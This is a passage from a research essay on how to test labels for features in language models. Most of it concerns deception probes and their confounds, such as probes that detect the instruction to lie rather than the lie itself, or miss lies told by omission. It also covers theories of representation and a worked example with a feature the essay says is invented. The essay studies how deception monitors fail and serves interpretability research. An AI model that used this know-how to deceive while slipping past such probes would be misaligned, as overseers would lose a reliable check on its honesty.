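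Kaiser and Enderby found similar results in other models, including Llama 3.1 70B, and conclude that there is no clear evidence that the models' denials of consciousness are untruthful. Their study replies to Berg and colleagues but does not reanalyse that work, since it used neither the same features nor the instructions to focus on focusing. Two other classifiers were much less stable, and the output of one rose from about 0.15 to 0.77 when the researchers forced Qwen to say yes. A classifier that works on questions about bruises may also fail on questions about consciousness, because nobody knows the correct answers to those.

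Other papers from 2026 support readings in which the model is not hiding anything. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) discusses a possibility that Berg and colleagues mention among their limitations, that a model may copy the way people write about their experiences without representing this as a performance. The deception features would then stay inactive. This explains how a claim could be empty without being a lie, but not why strengthening the features makes such claims rarer. *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs and values* (2026) fits the training explanation better. Its intervention, called safety ablation, raised three models' average ratings of their own minds from 2.18 to 4.75 on a scale from 0 to 10, while their benchmark accuracy did not change. The intervention was not based on features labelled "deception", so a model can start claiming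 a mind without any change to its honesty.

### Probes that learn from lies

Researchers can avoid automatic labels by training a probe on a model's honest and deceptive responses. The label then comes from what the model did, so a false statement can count as a lie even if it never mentions lying. In *Among Us* (2025), which uses another game of hidden roles, probes trained on models told to pretend to be dishonest detected lies in the game with AUROCs above 0.95. The study also found two SAE features that detected deception well, but steering with them did not make the model lie less.

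The training examples usually differ in more than honesty. If a researcher tells a model to be honest in half of the examples and to deceive in the rest, the probe can succeed by detecting the instruction. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) tested this by inserting responses that stated nothing true or false, and the probes still distinguished the two instructions. On the model's own responses, such probes did not rank actual lies consistently. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, found that the choice of instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in how well probes performed. They conclude that the instructions capture an intention to deceive. That may be so, but the simpler description "has been told to deceive" also fits the probes' success on responses with nothing false in them.

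Testing a probe on new subjects does not solve the problem if the format stays the same. *Rift* (2026) trained a probe on honest and false answers about geography, and the probe perfectly separated the two kinds of answer in science and history. *Rift* acknowledges that the probe may have learned the template that all the lies shared. A stricter test would keep the subject the same and change how the model is led to lie.

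### Wrong answers in the right brackets

Von Klinski and colleagues tested eight existing probes on crossed examples. They had three models answer factual questions both as a helpful assistant and as one of 15 characters who reject the facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Most probes separated the true answers from the false ones, but they could have done so by detecting the prompt alone, because every false answer came with a character prompt and every true one with the assistant prompt. The researchers therefore placed both the true and false answers after the character prompt.

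They also built tests that paired falsehood with something that usually accompanies truth. In one, the user asks for 7 + 6 and wants the answer in square brackets. The correct answer appears in round brackets and a wrong answer in square ones, so only the wrong answer follows the formatting instruction. The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B. An AUROC of 0 means that the probe ranks every false answer above every true one.

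| What the probe learned from | Separate prompts | Same character prompt | Wrong but obedient answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| True statements after honest or dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with a reason to lie or be honest | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false answers to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
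| New probe, trained partly on obedient falsehoods | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The fourth probe shows that researchers have to consider more than one confound. Its training examples paired the same prompt with both a truthful and a false answer, so it could not rely on the prompt, and it did well in the second test. But in those examples the truthful answer also repeated information from the instructions, while the false one contradicted it. The probe failed almost completely when following the instructions no longer meant telling the truth.

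Von Klinski and colleagues trained the new probe on simple facts, including questions where the instructions required the wrong answer. They designed this training to remove the confound tested in the last column, so the probe's perfect score there is unsurprising. Its result with the character prompt is more informative because none of its training examples contained such characters. The researchers expect that other confounds remain. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on all three of their confound tests but only 0.171 when both answers followed the character prompt.

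Von Klinski and colleagues define a lie as a statement that contradicts what the model consistently says as a helpful assistant. They chose this definition for safety reasons, since a false answer can harm users whatever caused it. But it doesn't require an intention to mislead, so even the new probe doesn't detect deception in the ordinary sense. A model that plays a flat-earther at a user's request, for example, counts as lying though it isn't trying to mislead that user. "Contradicts the assistant's usual answer" would be a more accurate label for what the probe detects.

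Larger collections of examples can separate more of these factors. *Telling FIBS* (2026) uses 163,016 transcripts labelled by whether they contain knowing falsehoods. Some have two assistant responses, in all four combinations of honest and deceptive, so a probe cannot predict whether the second is deceptive from whether the first was. In others, the assistant misreports what it did with a tool earlier in the conversation, which is closer to ordinary deception than denying that the Earth is round.

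Another open question is whether the lies a model tells under instruction resemble those it tells without being told to. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) trained probes on each kind and tested them on the other. It also distinguished fabrication from omission, and found that what detects deception can differ from what controls it. Omission is harder to detect for any probe trained on false statements. A stockbroker's report can be accurate in every sentence and still deceive the manager by leaving out the tip that led to the trade.

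## What each kind of label should have to show

Anyone who tests a label has to count some of the feature's responses as mistakes. The coffin feature's response to coffins, for example, is a mistake only if the feature represents coffee. Philosophers have long argued about what makes an internal state represent one thing rather than another, and several have recently proposed conditions that researchers can apply to neural networks.

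### Information, use and error

*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) distinguishes information from representation. Tree rings, one of its examples, carry information about a tree's age, but the tree does not use it. In the paper's account, representation also requires later steps in the system to depend on what a state is about.

According to *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025), unlike a representation, information in this sense can't be false. *Use and usability* (2026) describes a person looking through prisms who reaches left for an object on the right. The prisms shift everything in a regular way, so this person's visual activity carries as much information about the object as anyone else's, and measuring that information would not reveal the mistake.

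*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) connects this with the philosopher Jerry Fodor's disjunction problem. Suppose a feature responds to dogs and, at dusk, to foxes. It might represent dogs and misrepresent the foxes, or it might represent "dogs, or foxes at dusk" and make no errors. One influential answer is that evolution, or a history of successful use, gives a state its function, and the function determines what counts as an error. Training could give a network's states their functions in the same way. How the network uses a state is further evidence of what the state represents. Suppressing the coffin feature made the model write "casket" instead of "coffin", which favours the view that the feature represents some letters and did so correctly.

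Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns ideas of this kind into three criteria. They apply to a pattern of activations, meaning all the activations a network produces at one point across a task's inputs. The pattern should carry information about some property Z of the inputs, such as whether a noun is singular. The network should use that information to perform the task. It should also be possible, at least in principle, for an activation to misrepresent Z. Harding regards these criteria as building blocks for a theory of representation, not a complete definition.

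Harding measures the information as

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property before anyone looks at the activation h, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe's expected error, measured as cross-entropy, is never smaller than H(Z | h), so subtracting that error from H(Z) gives a lower bound on the information the activation carries about the property. If singular and plural nouns are equally common, H(Z) is 1 bit, and a probe with an error of 0.2 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits.

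To test whether a network uses the information about Z in an activation, a researcher removes that information, leaves everything else unchanged, and checks whether the network performs worse. It is difficult to remove only that information. Harding imagines a model that has to fill the gap in "The man with the children … at us" and correctly gives "waves" a higher probability than "wave". A researcher removes the information about which nouns are singular, and the model now gives both verbs the same probability. This could be because the model used the information, but the change may also have disrupted the model's analysis of the whole sentence, which would have had the same effect.

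The test for misrepresentation reverses this procedure. Suppose a model wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it has represented "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher changes the activation so that probes classify the word as a noun, again leaving other properties unchanged. If the model then classifies the sentence as grammatical, this misrepresentation explains its error.

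Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, gives two conditions for representing a concept and no separate condition for error. Part of a model represents a concept if it is active on instances of the concept, and if removing or changing it removes or changes the concept's role in the model's predictions. These conditions apply to scientific models in general, so the letter m in Newton's law of gravity represents mass. Freiesleben doubts that single units in image networks meet them. In one well-known project, researchers matched units to objects that people had outlined in pictures, and accepted a match if the two areas overlapped by as little as 4%. They linked up to 37 units in one network to "airplane". When they removed units, performance on the related class fell by only about 8% on average, but by 50% in one extreme case.

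Beliefs require more than either of these accounts, according to Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*. They have four conditions for an internal state that represents whether a sentence is true:

- Accuracy: it is mostly right about facts that the model should know.
- Coherence: it treats "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" alike, and gives the opposite answer when someone negates the sentence.
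- Uniformity: it works in the same way for cities, numbers and other subjects.
- Use: it helps to determine what the model writes.

Accuracy can be misleading if the other conditions aren't met. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier tested probes that were over 80% accurate on common facts, but accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% on a set that included negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France". Ma and colleagues make a similar demand for coherence when they require a reasoning feature to survive rewording.

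The main disagreement is about error. Herrmann and Levinstein consider Harding's misrepresentation criterion redundant for their purposes, because anything that represents truth could assign the wrong value to a sentence. *Representation in large language models* (2025) largely agrees with Harding about information and use but also leaves error out, because representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves. Leaving it out may be right in theory, but for feature labels the criterion has a practical benefit that the others lack, because a researcher who applies it has to specify in advance which responses would be mistakes, and few labels come with such a list.

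### Programs with flattering names

AI researchers faced a version of this problem long before they had features to label. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (McDermott, 1976), the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticised colleagues for using "wishful mnemonics". As Envisioning's *Wishful mnemonics* (2026) explains, they gave parts of their programs names such as UNDERSTAND or GOAL without evidence that the parts did what the names described. A neutral name such as G0034 would not have implied anything about what the part did. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell has since applied the phrase to descriptions of reasoning models.

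Feature labels have one advantage over program names like UNDERSTAND. Someone labels a feature after looking at what activates it, whereas a programmer could choose the name before the program had run. But the labeller still has to use ordinary words, most of which imply more than forty passages can establish.

A researcher can apply McDermott's idea of a neutral name by replacing "deception" with G0034 and writing down what the experiments support. For the Secret Agenda study, the result might be "G0034 has a label about deception, and was inactive in most of the examples of lying." That description would give nobody a reason to build a lie detector on the feature, although the original label might.

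### What causal evidence supports

Interpretability researchers often describe features with verbs such as "encodes", "controls" or "mediates". *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts such claims using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three levels of causal reasoning. Its example is a model's refusal of harmful requests.

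At the level of association, a researcher finds that some activations predict refusal. This shows that refusal can be read from that layer, but not that the layer produces it. At the level of intervention, the researcher changes the activations and the model refuses more often. This shows that the change affects refusal on the prompts tested, but the model may have other ways of producing refusal, and the effect may vanish on new prompts. A counterfactual claim is about what would have changed the outcome in a particular case, such as what would have made the model refuse a harmful request that it answered. This is much harder to show, because the researcher has to specify what else would have stayed the same.

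On this scheme, a label that predicts when a feature is active has only associational support. Steering adds evidence of an effect, but Joshi and colleagues warn that a direction can be effective for controlling honesty without being the model's own variable for honesty. The direction may combine several concepts or exploit a shortcut that the model doesn't normally use.

They also examined 186 claims in 50 papers and found that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence. Readers could easily conclude too much from such claims, but the finding does not show that the claims are wrong. The annotators judged a claim's strength largely from its verb, and a word such as "encodes" may mean less to specialists than to other readers.

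The evidence required for a label should depend on the claim being made. Joshi and colleagues hold that fixing a feature's meaning precisely requires counterfactual evidence, but that requirement seems too strict for modest labels. "Active on words beginning with 'coff'" describes an association, which a good sample of text can support.

### A graded standard

The standard below combines these conditions with the levels of meaning adapted from Panofsky. The combination is new, and nobody has yet tried it on a real model.

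| Claim | Test | Result that would refute it | Wording for a label that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface: the feature detects a cue, an object or an ordinary event | New examples, plus near misses | It misses many new cases, or near misses also activate it | "Active on the word 'coffee'" |
| Conventional: it tracks what forms stand for by custom | The same form under different customs, and different forms under one custom | Its activity stays with the form when the custom changes, or only one form activates it | "Tracks signs of agreement in the customs tested", with a list |
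| Contextual: it tracks what something means on an occasion | Identical wording in situations that change its meaning | Its activity on the identical wording stays the same | "Separates lies from honest statements, judged by the speaker's beliefs and intentions" |
| Use: the model relies on the concept | Intervention, compared with random changes of equal size | Behaviour changes no more than with random changes, or only the vocabulary changes | A wording from an earlier row, plus "and the model uses this when…" |

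Higher-level labels aren't better than lower-level ones. A feature that tracks greetings should be a poor detector of raised hats, since people also raise their hats to wipe their foreheads. A researcher can combine a claim about use with any of the other claims. The researcher should always choose the pass mark before the test and publish the score with the label. Herrmann and Levinstein treat their conditions as matters of degree. A qualifier such as "usually" or "in English prose" is often the most informative part of a label.

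Surface claims must be tested on new examples, because researchers who search thousands of features will find some that fit by luck. If 32,768 features had no connection with a concept, and each had a 5% chance of passing a test for it, about 1,640 would pass. Enkhbayar (2025) addresses this in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* by giving each feature an artificial twin, which has the same correlations with other features but no connection of its own with the answer. Of the 512 most active features in one layer of a small model, 129 scored far enough above their twins to count as relevant to whether a film review was positive. Some of the rest may carry a weak signal, so Enkhbayar goes too far in concluding that they are noise. Near misses matter as much as new examples. For a "deception" feature, Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* suggests testing sarcasm, fiction and hypothetical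 cases, which it says researchers rarely do.

Researchers should test a label that claims a conventional meaning, such as "agreement", across different conventions. A nod means yes in London but traditionally means no in Bulgaria, where people shake their heads to agree. A feature for agreement should therefore respond to a nod in a story set in London and to a shake of the head in one set in Sofia. This test guards against assuming that a sign has a fixed meaning, as interpreters did with the dog in van Eyck's portrait. The feature should also respond to a thumbs-up, a signature or the word "yes" when they express agreement.

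**Contextual claims.** Even if the sentence under test is identical, the text that sets up the situation can contain cues that a feature might respond to. One remedy is to use the same words in a different arrangement. A story could say that Anna drew the Fascist card and Ben the Liberal one, or the reverse, before Anna says "I am a Liberal". A feature that responds only to the presence of certain words would respond the same way to both stories. The label must also specify whether it concerns what Anna intends, what Ben understands, or what her remark unintentionally reveals. Shatford's rule for cataloguers, which separates what a picture is of from what it is about, has a similar purpose.

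**A claim that a model uses a concept** needs evidence that the model's output depends on the concept and not just on related words. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model that has to choose an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple for a walk in the rain. A researcher shifts the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood. If the model now recommends the newspaper, it probably used that activation as a belief, since a change of vocabulary alone would not explain the choice. The researcher should also try removing the feature, keep changes within its normal range, and check whether unrelated abilities suffer.

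### White as mourning

In much of East and South Asia mourners traditionally wear white, while in most of Europe mourners wear black and brides wear white. Suppose a language model has a feature automatically labelled "white as mourning". The feature and all the results below are invented. The passages that activate it most describe Chinese, Korean and Indian families walking behind a coffin in white clothes, and the label scores 95% on ordinary text.

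The label is conventional because it describes the feature as responding to white clothes when they stand for mourning. The researcher sets a pass mark of 80% balanced accuracy, the measure used in the grief example.

The surface test uses 200 new passages from novels and newspapers. In 100 of them, people wear white at a funeral. The other 100 are near misses, including lilies on a coffin, snow on a grave, a nurse in uniform and a mourner called Mrs White. The feature is active on 91 of the first 100 passages and 11 of the near misses. Its balanced accuracy is 90%, so it passes as a detector of white clothes at funerals.

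For the conventional test, the researcher varies colour, culture and occasion independently. Each story takes place on an imaginary island, so the model can't rely on what it has learned about real countries. The opening sentence says either that mourners there wear white and brides wear black, or the reverse. Both versions contain the same words. A woman then arrives at a funeral or a wedding, dressed in white or in black, and the researcher records the feature's activity from that point on. There are 50 stories for each of the eight combinations. The table shows the percentage of stories in which the feature is active.

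| Scene | Mourners wear white, brides black | Mourners wear black, brides white |
|---|---|---|
| White clothes at a funeral | 92% | 86% |
| White clothes at a wedding | 8% | 6% |
| Black clothes at a funeral | 10% | 12% |
| Black clothes at a wedding | 2% | 2% |

The label fits only the stories in the top left cell. The feature is active on 92% of those and on an average of 18% of the others, so its balanced accuracy is 87%. That score alone is not enough to accept the label.

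But a surface detector can tell six of the eight combinations from the top left cell by colour or occasion alone. Only the two cells in the top row show whether the custom matters. On those 100 stories the feature's balanced accuracy is 53%, the average of 92% and 14%, which is little better than guessing. The gap of six percentage points between the two cells has a margin of error of about twelve, so it could easily be due to chance. The feature responds to white clothes at funerals whether or not they stand for mourning, so the conventional label fails.

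The table is also evidence against a broader label, "mourning dress". A feature for mourning dress would be active on black clothes in stories about funerals where mourners wear black, but this one is active on only 12% of those stories.

The researcher doesn't need to test the feature on white headbands or lanterns, because the label has already failed half of the conventional test. A contextual test would also be premature. It might use the sentence "She came downstairs in white" first about a widow and then about a wife who wears mourning to her husband's birthday party to tell him he is dead to her. Both meanings depend on the custom of wearing white for mourning, which the feature doesn't respond to.

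The researcher can still test whether the model uses the feature by asking it 200 questions about the island, such as whether a woman in white at a funeral is probably a relative of the dead man. The model normally gets 90% right, compared with 86% when the feature is removed and 87% after random changes of the same size, so there is no sign that it relies on this feature to apply the custom. Strengthening the feature makes the model write about funeral processions in white, which would have looked like good support for the original label.

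The label should now read "white clothes at funerals, whatever the local custom". The model answers most of the questions correctly, so it must take the custom into account somehow, but not through this feature.

### Objections

Researchers who use a label only to find a hypothesis to test need only call it a candidate, so for this purpose the standard is less trouble than many of them would say. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, argue that SAEs may be less effective than simpler methods for detecting or steering a concept already chosen, but are especially good at finding concepts nobody thought to look for. For example, a researcher might use an SAE to arrive at the hypothesis that surprise makes people click on headlines, then test it by rating headlines for surprise and comparing the clicks. The test doesn't use the feature,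 so a slightly wrong label does little harm.

The standard for a label changes when the feature's activity replaces a direct check, as it would in a monitor for deception. Some researchers would still judge the feature by whether it works on a well-chosen test task. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on the test task means little unless it rules out explanations of that success under which the feature would fail in deployment. Ruling out those explanations amounts to testing the label.

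No finite test can exclude every cue. After Herrmann and Levinstein added negations to their sentences, a probe for truth might still have tracked "true and easy to verify online" or "believed by most Westerners". When a label passes, the tests have therefore ruled out only certain alternatives, and the researcher should list them. Readers can then add others. Without the list, they can't tell which alternatives the researcher considered.

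A harder objection is that cues are often part of the concept. Wearing certain clothes is part of mourning in many cultures, and a painted wheel helps make a figure Saint Catherine. Freiesleben distinguishes features that define a class, such as the shape of a sweater, from likely cues. People use some of these cues, such as a sweater's pleats, but not others, such as its typical texture. A model goes wrong when it gives a cue too much weight, for instance when a gibbon-like texture outweighs the shape of a panda. The crossed test measures this because it includes cases in which cue and concept conflict.

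Human readers have to decide which cues are essential. If competent readers still see grief in a passage after the word "grief" is removed, a grief feature should respond to it too. But the words "I promise" may be part of the promise itself if readers no longer see one without them, and then it is not an error if a promise feature doesn't respond. It therefore matters that Keeman's vignettes had no independent readers.

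Strict tests would reject a concept that a network spreads over many units only if researchers insisted on testing the units one at a time. Harding's criteria apply to whole patterns of activation, and Freiesleben allows a part of a model to be a combination of smaller parts. If 37 units respond to aeroplanes, removing one may have little effect even though the group represents aeroplanes, so the researcher should label and test the group. With a large group, however, a powerful probe can combine pieces of information in a way that the network never does. Harding suggests letting probes read the activations only in ways that the rest of the network plausibly could.

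Finally, most of the standard applies even though a network has no culture or intentions to interpret. The customs and most of the intentions belong to the people in the text, so a feature could track Anna's lie even if the model has no intentions. Panofsky's idea of a symptom can also apply without an intention. For example, the feature for white funeral clothes might be evidence of the model's training texts, in which people seldom wear white to a funeral unless it stands for mourning.

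A label such as "the model is deceiving the user" requires the model to have an intention, or something that works like one. Williams and colleagues describe proposals to weaken the definition, so that a model deceives whenever it persistently misleads users in predictable ways. They point out that there would then be no reason to look inside the model, because an observer could establish deception from the outputs alone. Evidence for the stronger claim, that the model intends to deceive, would have to show that it chooses its statements for their effect on the user. For example, the model might tell one user a falsehood and another a misleading truth, but do neither when the user already knows the facts.
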